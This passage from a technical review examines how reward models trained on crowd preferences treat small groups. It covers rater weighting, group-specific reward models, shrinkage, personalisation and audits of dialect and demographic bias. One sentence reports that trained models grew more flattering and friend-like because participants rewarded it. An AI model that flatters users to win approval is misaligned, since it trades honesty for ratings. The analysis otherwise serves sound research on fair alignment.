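These differences of about four or five percentage points are small but statistically significant. They are encouraging for small datasets because the models' behaviour changed measurably with few ratings. Only 138 participants were Black and each gave five ratings per quality, so the models in that comparison learned from at most 690 different ratings per group. Training on a group's ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other, so women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not significantly change emotional awareness.

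Black and conservative participants had been more willing to call an answer emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings may have learned a different standard from the one GPT-4o-mini applied. The results therefore don't show that feedback from white participants or liberals is better. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but nobody asked Black participants whether the model trained on their ratings seemed more emotionally aware to them.

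### Keeping or removing disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The middle column gives the estimated number of training examples each method leaves.

| Method | Training examples (approximate) | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
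| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | at most 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that gain could come from having three times as many examples, and keeping only unanimous ratings probably did poorly because so few were left. But averaging leaves only one example per answer and did nearly as well as keeping everything. Averaging preserves some of a dissenting rater's influence, whereas a majority vote removes it, so the dissenting ratings seem to have carried useful information. However, the experiment measured toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show whether the dissenters were happier with the new answers.

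Finer rating scales helped too. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale, and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale that dropped neutral ratings. A lived-experience project in which participants only choose the better of two replies may therefore lose information they could give with little extra effort.

Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together reduced it by only 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount either way. A developer who adds voice-hearers' judgements about whether a reply is patronising to a crowd's judgements about safety should check whether the safety gains persist. The choice of algorithm had an even larger effect on toxicity, as training on the same combined ratings with group relative policy optimization instead of DPO reduced it by only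 0.020.

### Census share and the case for exceeding it

Balancing a panel corrects for who happened to sign up, which can matter a lot for a large group but does very little for people with a rare condition. If one adult in 200 hears voices, a balanced panel of 145 would include fewer than one voice-hearer on average. In the earlier example, the voice-hearers supplied 300 of 100,300 comparisons, and raising them to their 0.5% share of the population would require a weight of only 1.7 on each of their comparisons. The predicted probability of the referral reply would then fall from 0.6985 to 0.6975. The voice-hearers would need 40% of the total weight for the two replies to tie.

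Balancing raters to match the census could even reduce the group's influence. If a developer added 30 voice-hearers to PRISM's 1,394 raters, they would make up about 2% of the pool, four times their share of the population. A lottery with a census quota would give each of them a 2.4% chance of selection, compared with an average of about 10%. So a developer who deliberately recruits an affected group and wants its judgements to count needs a justification other than representativeness.

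The case for giving some raters more weight depends on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Coyne places the InstructGPT project in the first category, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. If raters are there to extend the company's judgement, a voice-hearer who disagrees with the company does that job badly, and may fail the screening test before anyone decides how much weight to give their ratings.

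Concerns about authority support weighting groups in proportion to their share of the population. Coyne holds that a group of raters can claim the right to settle a disputed question only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Thirty people recruited through a support group don't meet either condition just by having lived experience. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* requires both proportionality and population-bounded manipulability, which links how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences to the group's size. Upweighting a small group by a factor of 222 would break that link. Coyne also mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to earn a seat, but this justifies giving them a seat more easily than giving them 40% of the weight.

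A stronger reason to include people with lived experience beyond their census share is that they can provide evidence other raters lack. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they are able to know, to argue that often only those in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. On this view, they are recruited to cover a wide range of harms, so their share of the population doesn't matter. For example, if the question is whether the referral reply makes people stop confiding in a chatbot, someone who stopped confiding in people because they responded with referrals knows something about the answer, while most crowd workers are guessing. Collecting more guesses doesn't correct a mistake that all the crowd workers make.

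A developer can also question which population the shares should refer to. Voice-hearers may be 0.5% of adults but most of the people who tell a chatbot that they are hearing a voice again. If influence should be proportional to how many people an answer affects, voice-hearers should get most of the weight on those prompts and almost none on prompts about tax returns. This argument justifies giving the group much more than its census share while keeping influence proportional, and it matches the InstructGPT paper's suggestion about minority labellers. It does not justify applying a single large weight to all of the group's judgments.

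Giving a group more weight than its census share is open to several objections. Many groups could claim special knowledge, and since the weights on any one subject must add up to 100%, somebody has to choose between them. A few dozen recruits may represent their group badly, especially if they all came from one clinic or campaign, and a large weight shrinks the effective sample size. People can also prefer things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues give the example of participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. A company might also use the panel to deflect blame. Coyne warns that developers can appear to hand responsibility to independent raters while keeping most of the control.

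The objection about harmful preferences also shows a limit of the argument from evidence. Evidence can be wrong, so a developer who gives voice-hearers extra weight because they know more must be willing to reduce that weight if, for example, a clinical study finds that the coping reply delays treatment. Anyone who wants the group's choice to be binding even then is claiming that the group has authority, and has to explain where that authority comes from.

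Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing suitable raters for each, which would avoid having to find one correct weight. For the man who hears voices, members of the group could judge whether a reply would make them stop talking, clinicians could judge whether it misses a sign of danger, and the company could decide how formal the chatbot should sound. Someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts when a reply that keeps the man talking also carries some clinical risk. That decision would at least be visible, whereas with pooling, each group's influence depends on how many comparisons it supplied.

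## Experiments that train a reward model for one group of real raters

A developer who gives a group its own reward model doesn't have to decide how much the group's judgements should count against everyone else's. Developers usually build one by further training a global reward model on the group's comparisons. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this with real people. The researchers used raters from seven countries in the PRISM dataset as their groups, and left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they regarded those opinions as the majority's.

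The groups were about as large as those in a lived-experience project. Kirk and colleagues had recruited 91 people born in South Africa, 69 in Mexico, 65 in Australia, 64 in New Zealand, 63 in Chile, 50 in Canada and 47 in Israel. Oh and colleagues trained on about 85% of each country's raters and tested on the rest, so each test set came from about seven to 14 people. They do not report the number of comparisons, but their percentages are consistent with test sets of 122 comparisons for Mexico, 462 for Chile, and 281 to 411 for the other five. If the raters in the training sets made as many comparisons per person on average, each training set would have contained very roughly 1,400 to 2,600. A developer would get 1,800 comparisons from 300 rankings of four answers, because each ranking contains six pairs.

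### A filter and a weight

Oh and colleagues' method uses the global model to sort the group's comparisons before training. Let d be the global model's score for the answer that the group member preferred, minus its score for the answer that the group member rejected. A negative d means that the global model disagrees with the person. The method then applies two rules:

keep the comparison only if σ(d) < t

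weight = min(1, e^(d/b))

With the threshold t at 0.5, the filter keeps only comparisons on which the global model disagrees with the group member, on the reasoning that the global model has already learned the rest. The weight then reduces the influence of strong disagreements, and a smaller b reduces it more sharply.

In one example, a South African asked how many countries use the death penalty. The person gave 85 out of 100 to an answer that said 53 and cited Amnesty, and 30 to one that said a precise number was hard to provide. The global model scored the first answer −0.06 and the second 1.02, so d is −1.08. These scores give the first answer a 25% chance of being preferred, and the comparison passes the filter. With b at 1, its weight is e^(−1.08), or 0.34, so it counts about a third as much as a comparison in which the global model scored both answers equally.

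### What the group's comparisons changed

The researchers tested the method on a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and on the reward model of Tülu 3, which has eight billion parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven countries. The fourth column is calculated from the published figures.

| Further training | Small model, all test pairs | Small model, pairs the global model got wrong | Small model, pairs the global model got right | Tülu 3, all test pairs |
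|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.55% | 0% | 100% | 62.55% |
| All the country's comparisons | 62.12% | 27.37% | 87% | 62.86% |
| Filter only | 46.87% | 63.01% | 36% | 39.11% |
| Weight only | 61.13% | 18.21% | 92% | 63.01% |
| Filter and weight | 62.72% | 40.57% | 78% | 61.36% |
| Filter and weight, tuned | 63.42% | 28.69% | 88% | 61.79% |

Plain fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy by a net 3.6 points. Out of every 100 test pairs, it corrected about 11 of the global model's mistakes and introduced about eight new ones. Nearly three quarters of the global model's mistakes remained after fine-tuning.

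The filter by itself raised accuracy on the global model's mistakes to 63%. But it keeps only comparisons where the rater rejected the response that the global model scored higher, so a model can fit all of them by reversing the global model's scores. Complete reversal would give an overall accuracy of 41.45% with the small model and 37.45% with Tülu 3. The filtered models scored 46.87% and 39.11%, so they seem to have learned mainly to reverse the scores. A developer who tested a voice-hearers' model only on disagreements with the crowd could mistake this for learning what is distinctive about voice-hearers' preferences.

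The full method's lead over plain fine-tuning is small and uncertain. The tuned method led by 1.3 points, but the seven test sets contain only about 2,265 comparisons, so each average has a margin of error of at least two points. Oh and colleagues describe no separate validation set, and the tuned settings (t = 0.7 and b = 1.1) were those with the highest accuracy in their own results, so 63.42% is probably a little high. The untuned method's advantage depended on Mexico, where accuracy rose from 51.64% to 67.65% on 122 comparisons. Without Mexico, plain fine-tuning did slightly better than the untuned method.

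There is better evidence that the choice of comparisons matters. Average accuracy was 60.26% when the researchers kept a random 58% of the comparisons and weighted them in the usual way, but it rose to 63.73% when they used the filter to choose the same number.

Tülu 3's accuracy started at 62.55%, about where the small model finished, and the best variant raised it by less than half a percentage point. A stronger global model may already predict most of what a country's raters choose, or a couple of thousand comparisons may be too few to improve it.

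The experiment also lacks a control to show whether the small model learned anything about the countries. It may have learned only how people judge PRISM answers, which are short because the researchers asked for about 50 words, and which come from 2023 models. Data from any PRISM raters could have taught it that. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained an ordinary pooled reward model on PRISM raters from all countries, and it predicted 64% of the choices of raters who were not in its training data. A version with half a billion parameters predicted about 61%. The comparison is rough because the test pairs differed, but the country models did no better. Fine-tuning on Chileans and testing on Israelis would have helped to separate the two explanations.

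A second test, on international survey questions, has a similar gap because the published comparison leaves out the plainly fine-tuned model. Oh and colleagues compared a reward model's scores for the possible answers with the share of each country's respondents who chose them. Average similarity across four countries rose from 82.99 to 89.68 out of 100, although it fell slightly in Australia. The researchers had picked those four because their method had done best there on PRISM.

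### When strong disagreement counts as noise

Oh and colleagues give a reasonable argument for the weight. A recorded choice may be a real preference or a mistake, and they assume that real differences between cultures are mostly subtle. If so, a choice that contradicts a strong global consensus is more likely to be a mistake. One of their examples of extreme disagreement is an answer about cheesecake that ends in stray program code. They also want to keep a country's model from learning offensive views as if they were cultural differences.

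The same rule could remove what a lived-experience project set out to collect. Suppose the global model scores the referral reply three points above the coping reply, but voice-hearers choose the coping reply in 240 of 300 comparisons. With b at 1, each of those 240 comparisons gets a weight of e^(−3), or about 0.05, so together they count as about 12. The 60 comparisons in which they chose the referral reply keep their full weight. A model trained on the weighted comparisons would then predict that voice-hearers choose the referral reply 83% of the time, although they chose it only 20% of the time.

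In general, weighting without the filter adds the crowd's lead to the group's. The voice-hearers' choices imply a lead of 1.39 for the coping reply, so the other reply wins whenever the crowd's lead for it is larger. With the crowd's lead of 0.85 from the earlier example, the coping reply would still win, but with a probability of 63% instead of 80%.

Adding the filter creates the opposite distortion. At a threshold of 0.5, it removes the 60 choices for the referral reply, so the fifth of voice-hearers who wanted that reply no longer have any influence. The remaining 240 choices all favor the coping reply, and its lead keeps growing until training stops.

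The weighting also depends on the global model being right when it is confident, and in one of Oh and colleagues' examples it was confidently wrong. A 58-year-old Canadian who felt too old to learn Japanese preferred a reply that began to answer the question. The global model strongly favoured a reply that continued the user's message, written as if by another 58-year-old who wanted to learn Japanese. It scored the preferred reply −1.5 and the other 4.75, so the person's sensible choice got a weight of 0.002.

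The gap between a PRISM rater's two scores also shows how strongly the rater felt, but the weight doesn't depend on that gap. A Chilean rater scored two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, nearly a tie, and the comparison got a weight of 0.5. The death-penalty comparison, with a gap of 55 points, got a weight of 0.34.

A lived-experience project could check for slips by asking several people to judge the same pair. If each person had a 10% chance of choosing the wrong reply by accident, the chance that eight or more out of ten would do so is about four in ten million. If that many raters disagreed with the global model, it would be strong evidence of a real difference. With ten people per pair, however, 300 comparisons would cover only 30 pairs. This check isn't possible with PRISM, because each participant wrote their own prompts and was the only person to judge the answers.

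### Trusting a rater according to the amount of data

Statisticians have an older way to deal with unreliable small samples, called shrinkage. It pulls an unusual estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when there is less data behind it. Raj applies this to individual raters, who use rating scales differently. One person may give most answers 80 and another may give the same answers 60. PEBS leaves the reward model alone and fits a correction for each rater:

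rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + error

It then shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the average. For the offset, the formula is

final offset = ω × rater's own offset + (1 − ω) × average offset, where ω = B / (B + S/n)

B is the variance of the offsets between raters, S is the variance of a single rating around its prediction, and n is the number of ratings the person gave. In PRISM, B is about 116 and S about 552. Someone with six ratings therefore gets an ω of 0.56, and someone with 60 gets 0.93. If both rate answers 20 points higher than average, PEBS raises its predictions by about 11 points for the first person and 19 for the second.

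Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM raters. Compared with one correction for everybody, it reduced the typical error in predicting a new rating by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Individual corrections without shrinkage reduced the error by 7.02%, but they needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common correction. PEBS did better than the common correction from five ratings on, but worse with about three, so Raj recommends waiting until a person has given five ratings before using it.

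PEBS predicts ratings better, but it doesn't predict choices any better. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with and without individual corrections, because changing the slope and offset never changes which of two answers scores higher as long as the slope is positive. If the reward model puts the referral reply first, it stays first for every voice-hearer. Corrected scores could still affect some kinds of policy training, where the size of the gap between scores matters. But Wang and colleagues, in their work on personalising group relative policy optimization, note that the advantage in this method does not depend on the scale of the rewards. A rater's slope and offset therefore cancel out if the same correction applies to all the answers in a batch.

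Shrinkage would be more useful to a small group if a developer applied it to the preference itself. Suppose the crowd gives the referral reply a lead of 0.85, and different groups' leads are spread around this value with a variance of 1. If voice-hearers choose the coping reply in eight of ten comparisons, ω is about 0.62 and the coping reply gets a lead of 0.53. If they choose it in 240 of 300, ω is 0.98 and the lead is 1.34, almost what their own choices imply. Oh and colleagues' weight gives a disagreement less influence the larger it is, whereas shrinkage preserves a large disagreement once enough comparisons support it.

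Shrinkage still disadvantages unusual people who provide little data. In Raj's test, 28.1% of raters got worse predictions. Raj warns that raters with few ratings may come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, and recommends checking the effect on minorities where rare views matter.

### Learning a group's preferences from a few examples

Earlier researchers tried to avoid training a new model for each group. In *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) added a small neural network to a language model and trained the network on many groups in turn. In each round, they gave it some of a group's answers to survey questions and had it predict the others. The network learned to infer a group's views from a few examples, and could then do so for a new group without further training. GPO later did badly for minorities in the PAFO experiments.

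With 15 or 20 example questions, GPO beat the next-best method by an average of 7.1% on surveys of 22 demographic groups in the United States and by 8.4% on surveys of 14 countries. Separate reward models trained on the same few examples did worse than language models fine-tuned for each group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward models overfit.

These examples contained far more information than 15 comparisons, because each one gave the share of a whole group that had chosen each option in a survey. The questions were also multiple-choice, and predicting what share of a country will choose "approve" or "disapprove" is a different task from comparing two long replies to a man who hears voices.

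*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPO on individual PRISM users. GPO predicted 55% to 56% of their choices, while an ordinary reward model trained on pooled PRISM data predicted 62% to 64%. The test was deliberately hard, since it kept only pairs on which several language models disagreed. The paper also introduces a method in which a language model writes a description of each user from their past choices. These descriptions helped when a language model acted as the judge, but adding them to the trained reward model made no clear difference.

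For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected 1.37 million comparisons from 187 groups, each a Reddit forum (subreddit). They treated a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it received at least twice as many votes. They then trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name in front of the question. Adding the name raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on science, 0.3 on finance, 0.8 on politics, 1.1 on history and 1.2 on gender and sexuality.

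The subreddit's name had a larger effect on policies trained with DPO. Human annotators, most of whom were not regular members, guessed which answer the subreddit would vote for. They chose the answer from the policy given the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the one from the ordinary policy 37.1% of the time, with the rest tied. When the researchers instead gave the policy the name of a random subreddit from the same subject area, GPT-4 chose its answers over those written with the right name in only 41% to 48% of comparisons.

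Kumar and colleagues also found that the name helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question. Someone who writes that the voice they hear has started again has already revealed the most relevant fact, so a group label may add little to that prompt. The label could help more when the same person asks about sleep or a new job without mentioning the voice.

*COMPO* treats each community as having a single preference. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tries to preserve disagreement within a group. Its model first predicts the range of beliefs in the group, then answers in line with one of them. This approach would suit voice-hearers who split 80 to 20, but it needs a separate model for every group.

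The most realistic test so far suggests that personal data add little to a good pooled dataset. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. Training on everyone's PRISM comparisons raised the average rating by 4.33 points out of 100 over the original model. Adding a short learned code for each person, based on that person's own comparisons, raised it by a total of 5.78 points. The personal codes therefore added only about 1.5 points, even though people were rating a model fitted to their own past choices.

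Training partly taught the models a general preference for longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Controlling for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, though the personalised model kept some of its lead. Both models also became more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, which participants rewarded. A reward model trained on voice-hearers' rankings could learn the same preferences, which would raise its accuracy without teaching it anything specific to hearing voices.

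This result may understate what voice-hearers could add on prompts about voices, because it used individual codes rather than a group model and PRISM participants mostly chose ordinary subjects. It still means that a project should compare its group model with one trained on equally careful data from other people, since an improvement over an off-the-shelf model could come from the group's preferences or from the more careful data.

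### Knowing who is typing

A group's reward model is useful only if the system can determine when to apply it. Reddit provided the community's name with every post, and PRISM recorded where each participant lived. A chatbot often has only what the user has typed, and the user may have good reasons not to mention a diagnosis.

In the running example, voice-hearers choose the coping reply 80% of the time and the crowd chooses it 30% of the time. If the system estimates that the user is a voice-hearer with probability q, the chance that they would choose the coping reply is 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), which exceeds 50% only when q is above 40%.

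Guessing from unrelated conversations would rarely reach that level. Suppose one user in 200 hears voices, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of voice-hearers and 95% of everyone else. Only about 9% of the people it flagged would hear voices. The odds are much better when a prompt mentions a voice, but the chatbot would still have to distinguish an old voice from a new one.

Broad demographic labels are a poor substitute for information about the individual rater. Raj tested whether six characteristics were linked to how PRISM participants used the rating scale. Only the link with gender held up, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. In *PRISM-X*, a model given only a user's demographic details in its instructions received an average rating of 52. The average was 59 when the instructions also included a summary of the user's stated preferences and past choices,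 and 65 for the personally trained model. Much of the disadvantage of the models with written instructions came from their shorter answers.

A mistaken assignment could do harm if, for example, a frightened person hearing a voice for the first time gets the coping reply and delays asking for help. Even a correct assignment can give a user the reply they don't prefer, because one voice-hearer in five in the example prefers the referral reply. Kumar and colleagues warn that models fitted to a community can reinforce its stereotypes, exclude members who differ from the majority, and let others infer sensitive facts about users. For voice-hearers, this could create a record of a psychiatric condition they never chose to disclose.

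People also belong to several groups at once. Separate models for each country and each condition would not cover combinations of the two, such as Chileans who hear voices. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than any lived-experience project could collect rankings for.

Users seem more willing to accept personalisation that they control. Kirk and colleagues asked the *PRISM-X* participants how acceptable they found six personalisation methods. Methods based on people's stated preferences or ratings scored 74 out of 100 on average, while those that inferred things about people scored 53. A chatbot could let users choose a group's model in its settings and use the general model for everyone else. The personalised model in *PRISM-X* has a similar default, a shared code learned from all participants, which it uses for anyone it doesn't recognise.

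The chatbot may not need to know which group the man in the example belongs to. It could ask him whether the voice is familiar and whether it is saying anything new. The chatbot would learn more about which reply he needs from his answers than from a diagnosis, and he could answer without placing himself in any group.

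## Audits of reward models already trained on crowd data

Before recruiting voice-hearers, a developer could check how well existing reward models predict their choices. This audit doesn't require training a model. The auditor takes comparisons from people whose group is recorded, scores the same answers with a trained reward model, and compares how accurately the model predicts each group's choices. Many reward models are free to download, so the auditor can test a dozen of them on one dataset.

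### Gaps between PRISM participants

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They turned PRISM participants' ratings into comparisons and grouped the participants by each of nine characteristics. For each characteristic, they measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. The table's averages are calculated from their published figures, and its last column counts the models for which the groups differed significantly (p < 0.05).

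| Characteristic | Gap across the nine models (points) | Average gap | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 11.6 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 5.9 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Employment status | 1.3 to 5.3 | 3.7 | 8 |
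| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

Some of the large gaps in this table are not well established. The English proficiency gap is wider than the ethnicity gap but is significant for fewer than half as many models. One reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22).

The difference between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups and with the noise in the smallest ones. Suppose a model is 65% accurate for everyone, and each group supplies 300 comparisons. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about three points with two groups and about 8.5 points with ten. The significance tests allow for group size, but they treat comparisons as independent even though each participant made dozens, so the weaker results are less certain than they look. The differences by ethnicity and location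 are the most convincing, since they appear in nearly every model and their p-values are mostly tiny.

Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but note that the models' training data also differed. The largest model had the smallest gap for age and the largest for religion, so size is little assurance of fairness to any particular group.

### Repairing the gap by equalising scores

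The proposed repair, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), starts from answers that language models such as GPT-4o wrote to controversial questions while playing a member of each group. Li and colleagues collected pairs of these answers that a reward model scored very differently, then trained the model further on this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × average of (r(x, A₁) − r(x, A₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A₁ and A₂ are answers written for two different groups, θ denotes the reward model's parameters, and θ₀ denotes their values before the repair. The first term pulls the scores of A₁ and A₂ together, the second keeps θ close to θ₀, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

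The average gap over the nine characteristics fell from 5.9 points to 3.4 in a model with two billion parameters, and from 5.5 to 3.1 in one with three billion. But accuracy on the four parts of a standard benchmark also fell, by 3 to 6 points in the smaller model and by 5 to 11 in the larger one.

The gap can narrow because the model serves the worst-off group better or because it serves everyone else worse, and a model that scored answers at random would have no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for the groups that had been worst served and fell slightly for some of the others. But FaRM doesn't use any group's actual choices. In the running example, it would train the reward model to score the referral reply and the coping reply equally, although most voice-hearers want one and most of the crowd wants the other.

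### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven reward models using opinions instead of comparisons. The main dataset, OpinionQA, contains 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The auditor gives the reward model a question as the prompt and each option as a possible answer, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

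share of option c = e^(r(q, c)) / Σ e^(r(q, c′)), summed over all options c′

To measure alignment, Elle divided the distance between these shares and the group's own by the largest possible distance, subtracted the result from one, and averaged over all the questions. When the options have an order, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much of the total has to move and how many steps. For example, if a model's shares for "approve", "neutral" and "disapprove" are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group's are 20%, 30% and 50%, matching them means moving 30% of the total by two steps, a distance of 0.6. The largest possible distance is two, so the alignment is 0.7. For the PRISM data, where the options have no order, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which depends only on how much the two sets of shares overlap.

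Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. For PRISM participants as a whole, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model, while the groups' results for any one model were much closer together.

Part of that range may come from the size of the scores. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no. A reward model that scores yes 0.4 points higher than no gives yes a share of 60%, for an alignment of almost exactly one. A model that scores yes four points higher gives it a share of 98%, for an alignment of 0.62. Both models rank the group's preferred answer first, so they would have the same group accuracy.

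The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was more consistent across models. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The models' scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and tended to be furthest from those of people with extreme political views and members of some religious groups. Replacing one reward model with another might therefore change how closely the scores match people's opinions overall, but not which groups they match worst. Describing the group in the prompt barely improved the match.

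There are two reasons to be cautious about this order. Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so they are not independent. The measure may also favour groups that disagree among themselves. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, warn that spread-out predictions match spread-out opinions better even when the model is no closer to the group's views. People at the political extremes probably agree with one another more than most groups do, which could put them last with any model whose scores are close together.

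### The same text in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on the same content in mainstream English and in African American Language, a variety spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark in which each prompt has one preferred and one rejected answer, and converted the prompts and answers into African American Language using rules for grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted texts, by four points on average and seven at most. The drop was significant for 12 models.

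In one example, a user asks for help interpreting blood test results. With the mainstream texts, a reward model gave the higher score to a reply that recommended a health professional, but with the converted texts it gave the higher score to a reply that offered to review the results, even though the conversion had not changed the prompt.

When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models also gave higher average scores to replies in mainstream English than to replies in the user's dialect. The difference was between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer every user in mainstream English.

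The conversion could account for some of this. Speakers of the dialect had judged that the pronunciation rules preserved meaning well, but they rated the results only three out of five for naturalness. The converted blood-test reply contains the spelling "uploat", which a reward model might score lower in any dialect. A test with equally frequent random misspellings would have helped to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of odd spelling. Mire and colleagues also used texts that people had written in both varieties, mostly social media posts. Nine models scored the African American Language versions higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. However, these texts had no prompts, so they were a less natural test.

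Nobody asked speakers of African American Language which replies they preferred. Mire and colleagues assumed that the original preferences would still hold after the conversion. Their accuracy results therefore show that reward models handle the dialect less reliably, not that the models have learned the wrong preferences. Whether speakers want replies in the dialect is also uncertain. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

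*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found a less uniform bias than earlier work. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated word fragments found only in African American texts than to those found only in standard ones. In full reasoning problems, they penalised the dialect by an amount that varied with the task and the model.

### When each group asks about different things

Voice-hearers differ from the crowd in what they ask about as well as in what they prefer, and an audit that gives every group the same prompts can't capture the first difference. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to give each group its own prompts. They treated researchers in eight academic fields as occupational groups and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts per field. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a given title, and the real abstract was the answer.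 They assumed that abstracts are equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average score. In each of the eight models they tested, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different scores.

This design doesn't show that anyone is treated unfairly. Training fixes only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore score every answer about economics ten points higher without changing which answer it ranks first for any prompt, yet this test would report a large bias. The design also uses no human preferences. An audit of voice-hearers' own prompts would have to compare replies to the same prompt, and someone who hears voices would have to rank them.

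The same difficulty affects the finding in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) that a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. If this bonus is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels out in group relative policy optimization, which subtracts the batch average. The paper also reports that the reward model scored answers higher when they were tailored to the demographic in the prompt. This effect does not cancel out, so training would reward the policy for treating people differently.

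### Four explanations for the same gap

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model predicts 72.5% of the crowd's choices and 67.5% of the voice-hearers'. At least four things could produce this gap of five percentage points. The most obvious is pooling, where the model learned an average of everyone's choices and the crowd supplied most of them.

The training data may have contained very few prompts on the group's subjects, so the model would have to extrapolate from prompts on other subjects. The prompts in the audit can also matter. PRISM participants wrote their own, and if one group's questions produced answers of nearly equal quality, that group's choices would be harder to predict.

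The bias may also come from the language model that the developer turned into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same comparisons with the same settings. The reward models then scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions gave them to words about love and relationships. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to narrow this difference substantially. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. The test covered only single words, but it suggests that 300 rankings would do little to correct a general leaning of the base model.

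Finally, the group's labels may be noisier. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts the true preferences of both groups 75% of the time. Crowd members record their preference correctly in 95% of comparisons, and voice-hearers, perhaps because the subject is tiring or the replies are long, in 85%. The measured accuracies are then

crowd: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%

voice-hearers: 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5%

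The whole gap comes from the labels. This could partly explain the differences by English proficiency in PRISM, since people who find the answers hard to read presumably make more mistakes.

| Cause of the gap | A check that could reveal it | What 300 rankings from the group might do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Retrain with more weight on the group | Little, unless the developer upweights them or gives the group its own score |
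| Missing prompts | Search the training data for the subject | Possibly a lot |
| Base model | Retrain on the same data from another base model | Little, if the bias is general |
| Noisier labels | Have the same people judge the same pairs twice | Nothing, if they are equally noisy |

An audit of a finished model includes none of these checks, and most of them require the original training data. The published audits contain only hints about what causes the gaps. Li and colleagues point out that two of their models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, had the same base model but different preference data. Their gaps for religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points, so the data or the training method must matter. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference datasets, which they call a plausible partial explanation for the drop in accuracy. *The Dialect Tax* locates the problem at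 several stages. Elle found that dialect gaps persisted when models read text letter by letter, so the usual division into word fragments can't be the sole cause. Elle also found that the gaps were present before any preference training.

### How a small average hides a large gap

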